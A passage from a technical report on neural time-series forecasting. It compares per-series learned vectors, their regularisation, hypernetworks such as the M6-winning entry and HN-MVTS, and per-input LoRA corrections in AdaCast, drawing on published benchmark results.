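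They compared the models with the best possible forecast on simulated data, which covered 30,000 steps for 120 connected sensors, each with two coefficients of its own. The best possible forecast had an error of 0.319. A small graph network with a learned vector for each sensor reached 0.320 from only two past values. Without the vectors, the same network had an error of 0.537, and lowering it to 0.325 took 24 past values and four times as many units per layer. As in the earlier simulations, a long window made up for most of the accuracy lost without local parameters, but it required much more computation.

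The recurrent network scored 0.544 on this data with fully shared weights and 0.461 when each series also had a learned vector. Fitting 120 separate recurrent networks also gave 0.461, so adding vectors improved accuracy as much as fitting separate models did. On the Los Angeles data, separate networks were less accurate than the shared network without vectors, and the shared network with vectors was the most accurate of the three.

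### Keeping the vectors from overfitting

A learned vector might record something general about a series, such as a weekend peak, or it might only identify the series and so help the shared layers memorise its past. In *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2024) compared six ways to discourage this memorisation. They tested each with three kinds of network on six datasets of traffic, electricity, pollution and climate readings.

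| Method | Effect on the vectors during training | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Pulls them towards zero, large values most strongly | 0.45% |
| L1 penalty | Pulls them towards zero with a constant force | 0.58% |
| Clustering | Pulls each towards the centre of a learned group | 0.67% |
| Dropout | Sets random entries to zero | 0.94% |
| Forgetting | Resets them every few epochs, then lets them settle | 0.95% |
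| Variational | Uses a random draw around a learned average | 1.21% |

The two penalties resemble partial pooling. If every vector were zero, the model would be an ordinary global one, so penalties that pull the vectors towards zero also pull each series' forecast towards the shared one. The bottom three methods keep changing the numbers in the vectors so that the shared layers can't rely on their exact values. These methods did best on average, although the differences are small.

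The gain from adding vectors varied far more. For the recurrent network, it was 11% on Los Angeles traffic and 7% on Irish electricity, but less than 0.3% on pollution and on one of the climate datasets. With the graph network, unregularised vectors raised the error on pollution from 11.81 to 11.88, while applying dropout to them lowered it to 11.71, so whether vectors help can depend on regularisation. In a test on the Los Angeles data, dropout on the vectors alone improved the model, but regularising the whole network made it worse.

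Butera and colleagues acknowledge finding only indirect signs of memorisation. There is also evidence that vectors can hold meaningful information. When Cini and colleagues pushed the vectors of the Irish businesses into five clusters, each cluster had a distinct weekly pattern of electricity use.

### Adding and removing local parameters

The M4 results did not show how much a hybrid gains from its per-series parameters. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such parameters in newer networks by adding or removing them while keeping each architecture and its settings fixed.

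They used four standard datasets:

| Dataset | Series | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of individual customers | 321 | 1 hour |
| Weather measurements in Germany | 21 | 10 minutes |
| Road occupancy in San Francisco | 862 | 1 hour |
| Output of solar power plants | 137 | 10 minutes |

Each model forecast the next 96 values from the previous 96. The models were trained on the first 70% of the data and tested on the last 20%, and the scores are averages over three runs.

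Three of the four architectures use attention: a plain Transformer across time steps, iTransformer across series, and Crossformer across both. TimeMixer instead uses feed-forward layers at several time resolutions. To create global versions, Moretti and colleagues removed the learned vectors for each series from the plain Transformer and Crossformer, and removed the local parameters from the step in TimeMixer that rescales each series. iTransformer had no local parameters, so they added vectors to it. The table gives the mean squared error without local parameters, then with them.

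| Architecture | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.151 → 0.136 | 0.177 → 0.153 | 0.392 → 0.417 | 0.205 → 0.196 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 → 0.141 | 0.164 → 0.154 | 0.512 → 0.540 | 0.166 → 0.177 |
| TimeMixer | 0.180 → 0.151 | 0.178 → 0.164 | 0.463 → 0.464 | 0.367 → 0.366 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 → 0.139 | 0.170 → 0.154 | 0.409 → 0.435 | 0.197 → 0.189 |

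Local parameters lowered every model's error by 3% to 16% on electricity and by 6% to 14% on weather. On traffic, they raised the error of three models by 5% to 6% and made no difference to TimeMixer's. On solar, the results were mixed, and Crossformer's runs varied so much that its apparent increase in error may be due to chance. The gains on electricity were about half as large when measured by absolute error.

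Moretti and colleagues expect local parameters to matter more when the series measure different things than when they come from identical sensors. This fits the results for the weather data, whose 21 series are different physical quantities, and the traffic data, whose sensors all measure the same quantity. But vectors helped in the study by Cini and colleagues, where the road detectors were also alike. Those models received only an hour of past readings, while the four days given to the traffic models may already contain most of the information a vector could add. Input length doesn't explain everything, though, because the electricity models also received four days of data and still improved with vectors. For now, a forecaster has to test models with and without local parameters on held-out data.

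They also fitted linear models in all three forms. These are the squared errors for DLinear, which splits a series into a smooth trend and a remainder and forecasts each with a weighted sum of past values:

| Dataset | Local | Global | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Weather | 0.161 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| Traffic | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Solar | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.286 |

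The hybrid was no better than the global model on any dataset, even on weather, where separate models cut the error by 18%. This is probably because the hybrid was linear. Moretti and colleagues joined the vectors to its input, so each series could get its own constant but not its own coefficients. How far a hybrid can adapt to each series therefore depends on how it uses the per-series parameters.

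### Which part of a model gets the credit

These differences are large enough to change which architecture appears best. As published, TimeMixer has local parameters and iTransformer does not, and TimeMixer has a slightly lower error on the electricity dataset (0.151 against 0.154). But iTransformer's error is 14% lower when neither model has local parameters and 8% lower when both do. On the weather dataset, the published Crossformer beats the published iTransformer by 9%, but this lead disappears once iTransformer also has learned vectors.

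Moretti and colleagues argue that such comparisons are common, and that researchers credit new architectures with gains that come from other design choices. Papers often don't mention local parameters, and Moretti and colleagues found TimeMixer's only by reading the code. DeepAR has them in a less obvious form. Its input includes a label for each series, written as a row of zeros with a single 1. The network multiplies that 1 by a set of weights that no other series uses, which amounts to a learned vector.

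Their argument also covers calendar inputs. Adding these to PatchTST, another attention network, lowered its squared error by 7% on traffic data and 13% on solar power data, yet published studies often compare models that use calendar inputs with models that don't.

They then tuned a range of networks under the same conditions, giving each one local parameters and calendar inputs, and using longer input windows on three of the datasets. On weather, seven different networks scored between 0.147 and 0.149, while linear models, one for each series, scored 0.144. On electricity, a plain feed-forward network matched TimeMixer at 0.129, close to PatchTST's 0.125. Architecture still mattered on traffic, where PatchTST scored 0.345 and the next best network 0.362.

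Every network in this comparison had local parameters, so it can't show how much they contributed to the similar scores. The test that added and removed them can, but it may exaggerate their value because Moretti and colleagues gave both versions the same settings, and a global model often needs a longer window or a larger network, as the sensor simulation showed. In their 2024 study, Butera and colleagues had tuned network size and learning rate separately for each version, and the recurrent network still gained 11% from vectors on Los Angeles traffic. An undersized global network therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, although a longer window might have reduced it.

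The results may not apply to ES-RNN either. Every series in these four datasets has more than 17,000 values, whereas a monthly M4 series could have as few as 42. With so little data, a free vector would be much easier to overfit than a pair of smoothing coefficients.

Moretti and colleagues propose that each forecasting paper include a short standard form listing the model's type (local, global or hybrid), the parameters the series share, and the model's other inputs.

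### Series that arrive after training

A trained hybrid model has no vector for a series that appears after training, such as sales of a new product or readings from a new sensor. It needs to obtain one before it can forecast the series, while a global model can forecast it immediately.

Cini and colleagues trained a model on traffic sensors in three Californian districts, then adapted it to a fourth using one week of data. They froze the shared weights and fitted only the new vectors. This gave errors 3% to 7% lower, depending on the district, than retraining all the weights of a global model on the same week, and it left the forecasts for the old sensors unchanged. With a single day of data from one district, the advantage was only about 1%, or 5% with variational regularisation. Even a day of five-minute readings contains 288 values, nearly seven times the length of the shortest monthly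 series in M4.

Before any fitting, the forecasts can be very poor. Butera and colleagues ran a similar test in which the new sensors started with unfitted vectors. These are the mean absolute errors for the district with the largest effect:

| Data from the new district | No regularisation | Dropout | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.40 | 34.19 | 42.67 |
| 1 day | 29.61 | 27.25 | 28.38 |
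| 1 week | 26.60 | 25.87 | 26.03 |
| 2 weeks | 25.84 | 25.53 | 25.41 |

Dropout lowered the initial error by 40% in this district and by 11% to 18% in the others. A network trained with missing entries apparently depends less on having the right vector. The benefit nearly vanished after two weeks, when there was enough data to learn the new vectors.

Another solution is to calculate the vector instead of fitting it. In a 2026 paper on long windows, Butera and colleagues trained a shared network to turn an older stretch of any series into a vector, which a forecasting network then used together with the latest values. The same weights produce every vector, so this is a global model in this report's terms, and it can handle a new series that has enough history. Storing and reusing the vector also saves computation. With 720 older values and a window of 24 recent ones, a hundred forecasts require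 processing 3,120 values instead of 74,400. In tests on traffic, electricity and climate data, this design with a short window was often about as accurate as an ordinary network with a long one.

A product on its first day of sale has no history to summarise. In *TMAML*, Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) used a network that also takes fixed attributes of a series as inputs, such as a product's family, and trained it to adapt quickly. Each training step copies the shared weights, adjusts the copy slightly to the early part of one known series, and measures its error on the part that follows. It then changes the shared weights so that future copies will have lower error after the same brief adjustment. Each new series gets a complete local network that stays close to the shared one.

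Janssens and colleagues tested the method on products from an Ecuadorian retailer, products from M5, and electricity customers, with histories ranging from no data to a few forecast horizons. As a baseline, they trained the same network in the usual way and gave it the same brief adjustment. The new method was significantly more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in one. Compared with a naive forecast that repeated the spread of the available past values, it was better in two comparisons, worse in four and no different in ten.

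## Networks that generate parameters for each series

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is some or all of the weights of another network. A forecaster can use one to give every series its own forecasting model without fitting each model from scratch. Each series i has a short latent vector, z(i), found by training, and a shared network g turns this vector into the weights of that series' model:

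θ(i) = g(z(i); w)

forecast for series i = f(past values of series i; θ(i))

The hypernetwork's weights w are the same for every series. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) describes a model of this kind, which was part of the entry that ranked first overall in the M6 financial forecasting competition.

### A vector that changes the weights

Feeding a series embedding to a linear model leaves its coefficients unchanged, whereas a hypernetwork can set them separately for each series. For series A and B from the earlier example, whose right coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1, the hypernetwork could be as simple as

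coefficient for series i = 0.5 + 0.4 × z(i)

with z equal to 1 for A and −1 for B. A nonlinear network can get the same effect from an embedding, but here the forecasting model can stay linear.

A hypernetwork saves no parameters when each series has only one coefficient. Suppose instead that each forecast is a weighted sum of 12 past values, and there are 1,000 series. Separate models need 12,000 coefficients. A hypernetwork that calculates each coefficient as a constant plus a slope times z, the series' latent number, needs 12 constants, 12 slopes and 1,000 latent numbers, or 1,024 parameters in all.

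The saving restricts the model because one latent number moves all 12 coefficients together. If some series need a stronger seasonal pattern and others a longer memory, a single number cannot adjust the two independently. The longer the latent vector, the more local the model can be, from an ordinary pooled regression with no latent numbers to the equivalent of 1,000 separate regressions with 12.

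### Training and new series

Methods that train a model to adapt quickly, such as TMAML, use two nested loops. The inner loop fits the early part of each series, and the outer loop adjusts the shared weights to suit the later part. This takes a lot of computation, so the inner loop usually stops after a few steps.

Staněk proved that the two loops reduce to one if the inner loop finds the best possible local parameters and both loops measure error on the same data. The total error is then a sum with one term per series, and each latent vector affects only its own term. Minimising this sum over w and all the vectors at once gives the same answer as the nested procedure, so ordinary back-propagation is enough. However, because both loops use the same data, training no longer optimises forecasts of unseen values. Held-back data are used only to decide when to stop training.

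As with series embeddings, the forecaster can handle a new series by freezing w and fitting only its latent vector. This is like fitting exponential smoothing, except that the formula is learned during training.

### The M6 competition

M6 ran from March 2022 to February 2023 and covered 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like stocks. In each of twelve four-week rounds, teams gave five probabilities for every asset: that its return would rank in the bottom fifth of the 100, in the second fifth, and so on up to the top. The ranked probability score, RPS, compares running totals of these probabilities with the outcome:

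RPS = (1/5) × sum over k from 1 to 5 of (probability of fifth k or lower − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the asset finished in fifth k or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. It scores 0.24 on an asset that finishes in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 on one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 on one in the middle. Since 20 assets finish in each fifth, its average is always 0.16.

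Staněk's forecasting network had about 2,900 weights and took 81 inputs for each asset, mostly past returns, volatility and standard trading indicators. A hypernetwork with no hidden layers used a single latent number for each asset to set 45 weights, all in the forecasting network's last layer. All assets shared the other weights.

Staněk chose 450 stocks and 450 funds with volatility similar to that of the original 100 and added them to the training data. If some of them behaved differently in other ways, the model could account for the difference through their latent numbers.

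Training had two steps:

1. Train the forecasting network on all the assets together, ignoring which data came from which asset.
2. Add the hypernetwork with every latent number at zero, which leaves the forecasts unchanged, and train the latent numbers and shared weights together.

The second step often failed to improve the model at first, and Staněk had to repeat it with progressively smaller learning rates.

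### Predicting volatility

The entry had an RPS of 0.15689, 1.9% better than the benchmark, and came fourth in forecasting. It came sixth in a parallel investment contest and first in the combined ranking, which averaged the two placings.

Staněk found that the accuracy was "entirely driven by predicting volatility". An asset whose price moves a lot is likely to finish near the top or the bottom, and a calm one near the middle. Suppose half the assets are volatile and half are calm, with these probabilities:

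| | Bottom fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Calm | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

A forecaster who knows these probabilities has an expected score of 0.155, 3% better than the benchmark, even without knowing which assets will rise. In the real forecasts also, the network generally raised an asset's probability of being in the bottom fifth when it raised its probability of being in the top fifth.

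Such forecasts help little in picking investments, and every attempt to turn them into a profitable portfolio failed in tests on past data. Staněk instead placed equal bets on all 100 assets and changed their direction according to the entry's position on the leaderboard. In the eighth round, the entry bet against every asset, prices mostly fell, and its rank improved sharply. Staněk attributes the sixth place mainly to chance and doubts that it would be repeated. The overall win therefore depended heavily on bets unrelated to the hypernetwork.

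### What one entry can show

The fourth-place finish is better evidence, but the margins were small. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38 of the 163 teams in the full-year ranking beat the benchmark, all by less than 2.5%. Only three beat it in every round. With differences this small, another year of market movements could easily have produced a different order. The field was also weaker than its size suggests, since 25 teams submitted the benchmark forecasts and only 26 made a new submission for every round.

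The entry shows that a hypernetwork can work in a live contest, but it is much less certain whether the latent numbers helped. Staněk judged from the training results that the assets were fairly similar, that most of the improvement came from training on all of them together, and that adaptation was "secondary". The paper gives no figures for this. Scoring the network produced by the first training step on the same twelve rounds would have measured what the latent numbers added.

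Makridakis and colleagues again found that averaging helped. The average forecast of the top 5%, 10% or 15% of teams beat that of the best single team, though the top teams were known only after the results were in.

### Sine curves and M4 data

Two further tests give clearer evidence. The first uses artificial curves of the form

y = A × sin(x + b)

where each curve has its own height A and shift b. The model sees 5 or 10 points from a curve and has to predict the rest. Staněk trained the hypernetwork on 1,000 curves, with two latent numbers for each, then froze it and fitted only those two numbers for each of 600 new curves. The scores are mean squared errors. For comparison, predicting zero everywhere would score about 4.3.

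| Method | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.686 | 0.435 |
| Best of the other earlier methods | 0.405 | 0.201 |
| Hypernetwork | 0.022 | 0.014 |

MAML uses the nested loops described above to train a network's starting weights. It then has to adjust the whole network from five points, whereas the hypernetwork has to find only two numbers. Each of these learned numbers changed both the height and the shift of the curve, and together they could produce almost any curve in the family. The test suits the hypernetwork very well because the points contain no noise and the curves differ in exactly two ways.

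The M4 data are a harder test. Staněk forecast each series with a weighted sum of its past values, and a linear hypernetwork produced the weights from two latent numbers per series. The table compares this method's MASE with that of other methods. For each frequency, the clustering row shows the best result from all the numbers of clusters tried, which biases the comparison in favor of clustering.

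| Model | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 3.478 | 1.164 | 0.948 | 2.513 |
| ARIMA | 3.407 | 1.161 | 0.929 | 2.542 |
| Pooled regression | 3.059 | 1.222 | 0.957 | 2.275 |
| Regression on clusters | 2.990 | 1.197 | 0.930 | 2.179 |
| Regression with hypernetwork | 4.050 | 1.133 | 0.911 | 2.104 |

On quarterly, monthly and weekly data, the hypernetwork lowered the error of pooled regression by 5% to 8% and beat every other method in the table. This is a cleaner test of per-series parameters than M6 because forecasts use the same linear formula with and without them. For monthly series, the latent numbers mostly controlled how strongly a forecast depended on the latest value and on the same month in earlier years. ES-RNN uses 14 local parameters for much the same purpose.

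On yearly data, the hypernetwork had the highest error of any method, 32% above that of pooled regression. Staněk attributes this to overfitting, which is plausible because some of these series are very short. The failure is large enough to affect the overall result. When each frequency is weighted by its number of series, the average MASE is 1.73 with the hypernetwork, compared with 1.54 with pooled regression. A penalty on the latent numbers, like the penalties used on series embeddings, might have prevented the yearly failure. Staněk mentions that option but gives no M4 results for it.

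### Generating only the final layer

*HN-MVTS* (Savchenko and Kachan, 2026) adds a hypernetwork to existing forecasting networks. It adapts the model to each variable of a multivariate dataset, such as each sensor in a road network, whereas earlier hypernetworks for forecasting were mostly meant to follow changes in the data over time. The hypernetwork takes a learned vector for each series and generates the weights of the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into the forecast. All series share the other layers. The vectors start from the correlations between the series, which worked slightly better than starting from random numbers.

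After training, each series' vector is fixed, so the final layer the hypernetwork generates from it is fixed too. The program can calculate these layers once, store them and discard the hypernetwork, which makes forecasting as fast as with the original model.

Savchenko and Kachan tested the add-on with five networks on eight datasets, forecasting 48, 96, 192 and 336 steps ahead from the previous 336 values. They averaged the results over five runs. The add-on lowered mean squared error in 129 of the 160 comparisons, raised it in 30 and made no difference in one. The table shows the change in error 96 steps ahead for three of the networks.

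| Dataset | Series | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity customers | 321 | −4.4% | −0.8% | −0.9% |
| Transformer readings 1 | 7 | −4.0% | 0.0% | +4.5% |
| Transformer readings 2 | 7 | −0.9% | +0.4% | +0.5% |
| Traffic, PEMS03 | 358 | −1.5% | −6.6% | −2.8% |
| Traffic, PEMS04 | 307 | −3.6% | −10.2% | −9.3% |
| Traffic, PEMS07 | 883 | −5.6% | −11.9% | −8.7% |
| Traffic, PEMS08 | 170 | −13.8% | −13.7% | −14.0% |
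| Weather | 21 | −17.8% | +2.2% | −3.5% |

The add-on was least useful on the two sets of transformer readings, which account for 16 of the 30 increases in error. On the traffic data, most of the increases came from one network, ModernTCN, whose error on PEMS07 rose by as much as 18%. The other networks' gains on traffic contrast with Moretti and colleagues' finding that per-series parameters usually raised the error on a different set of Californian road sensors.

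DLinear's gain on the weather data is easier to explain. It matches the 18% that Moretti and colleagues got by fitting a separate linear model to each series, while feeding vectors to the model's input had not helped. The match may be partly luck because the datasets are split differently, but it is what one would expect if the 21 weather variables need different coefficients. PatchTST, which can already respond to each series in more complicated ways, gained nothing.

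Savchenko and Kachan did not compare the add-on with learning a separate final layer for each series directly. In the traffic tests by Cini and colleagues, separate output layers were about as accurate as learned vectors. The hypernetwork's advantage may therefore be that it needs fewer parameters. If the internal state has 128 numbers and the horizon is 96, a final layer has 12,288 weights, so 321 separate layers need 3.9 million. A shared linear hypernetwork with an eight-number vector for each series needs about 101,000 parameters, including the vectors.

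The tested version may not have had this advantage. The paper's text describes one small hypernetwork for all the series, but its formula and parameter count give each series its own. In the same example, separate hypernetworks would take 32 million weights, eight times as many as separate layers, and the series would share nothing in the final layer. Training also takes longer than the paper suggests. Savchenko and Kachan put the increase at 5% to 25%, but in their own measurements, PatchTST's training time more than doubled on one of the transformer datasets.

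### Adapting a pretrained model to each input

Pretrained foundation models can forecast a new dataset without any training on it. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) call this zero-shot forecasting in *GIFT-Eval* and say the models excel at it. Chronos-Bolt, one of these models, has 205 million weights. Its encoder turns the history of a series into internal states, and its decoder uses them to forecast nine quantiles for each of the next 64 steps.

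A forecaster who wants better accuracy on particular data can train the model further. A cheap way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

new matrix = W + c × B × A

Here c is a constant, B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 768 rows and columns, it contains 589,824 weights. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so the correction needs only 49,152 numbers. Every series in the dataset normally gets the same correction, which raises the old objection that shared weights average over differences between series.

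Nallagatla, Jacob and He (2026), in *AdaCast*, replaced the shared correction with one calculated for each forecast:

weights for this forecast = pretrained weights + g(last 512 values; w)

The frozen encoder first processes the 512 values. A generator, g, then turns the encoder's internal states into matrices A and B for all 12 blocks of the decoder. Training changes only the generator. Every B starts at zero, so the model begins with its original forecasts.

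AdaCast discards each correction after the forecast and stores no parameters for individual series. It can therefore forecast a new series immediately, without fitting a latent vector, as long as the series has some history. Like ES-dRNN, it is a global model, but its network generates many thousands of numbers for each forecast, rather than the two smoothing coefficients that ES-dRNN generates.

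### AdaCast against one shared update

Nallagatla and colleagues tested the generator after training it either on about five million windows from the GIFT-Eval project's training collection, which excluded the test datasets, or on the earlier part of the dataset it would forecast. In both cases, they also trained a single shared LoRA correction on the same data. The scores are mean squared errors for the next 64 steps.

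| Dataset | No update | Shared, other data | AdaCast, other data | Shared, same dataset | AdaCast, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.3616 | 0.3569 | 0.3593 | 0.3505 | 0.3431 |
| ETTh2 | 0.2517 | 0.2491 | 0.2450 | 0.2412 | 0.2370 |
| ETTm1 | 0.3109 | 0.3057 | 0.3017 | 0.2840 | 0.2603 |
| ETTm2 | 0.1487 | 0.1493 | 0.1485 | 0.1401 | 0.1385 |
| Weather | 0.1525 | 0.1515 | 0.1491 | 0.1301 | 0.1255 |
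| Exchange rates | 0.0673 | 0.0633 | 0.0594 | 0.0591 | 0.0571 |
| Average | 0.2155 | 0.2126 | 0.2105 | 0.2008 | 0.1936 |

On datasets that the generator had not trained on, AdaCast's average error was 1.0% lower than the shared correction's, but it did worse on ETTh1, one of the four ETT datasets of electricity transformer readings. When both trained on the target dataset, AdaCast did better on all six datasets, and its average error was 3.6% lower. Training on the target data reduced error more than generating separate corrections did. It lowered the shared correction's error by 5.5%, enough to beat the version of AdaCast trained on other data.

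AdaCast also had a lower average error than the other pretrained models with scores on all six datasets. The closest was TTM, at 0.2169, but TTM received no update, so the shared correction is the better comparison.

Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the input, since AdaCast trains a larger and more complicated set of weights. Nallagatla and colleagues therefore took the trained model and gave each input the correction generated for another, randomly chosen input from the same dataset. When the model was trained on the target dataset, this raised the average error from 0.1936 to 0.1977. The shared correction's error was 0.2008, so AdaCast kept over two fifths of its advantage even with the wrong corrections. Matching corrections to inputs accounts for at most the rest, because a wrong correction may do more harm than a neutral one. When the model was trained on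 other data, shuffling the corrections raised the error by only 0.6%, from 0.2099 to 0.2111, averaged over three runs.

The shuffling test also can't separate differences between series from changes within them, because a swapped correction could come from the same series at another time. Most of these datasets have only seven or eight series. Training one LoRA correction for each series would be a natural way to separate the two, but the paper has no such test.

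The approach also reduced the mean squared error of a second pretrained model, TimesFM 2.5, by 3.8% with training on other data and by 8.5% with training on the target dataset. Mean absolute error did not improve with training on other data, and the tests did not include a shared correction.

Generating a correction for each series takes more time and memory than reusing a shared one. On a single graphics processor, AdaCast took 2.6 milliseconds per series, compared with 0.23 for the shared correction, and needed 21.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.5. At those speeds, forecasting M5's 30,490 product-store series would take about 80 seconds instead of seven. A retailer that forecasts once a day would hardly notice the extra time, but the memory might require a more expensive machine.
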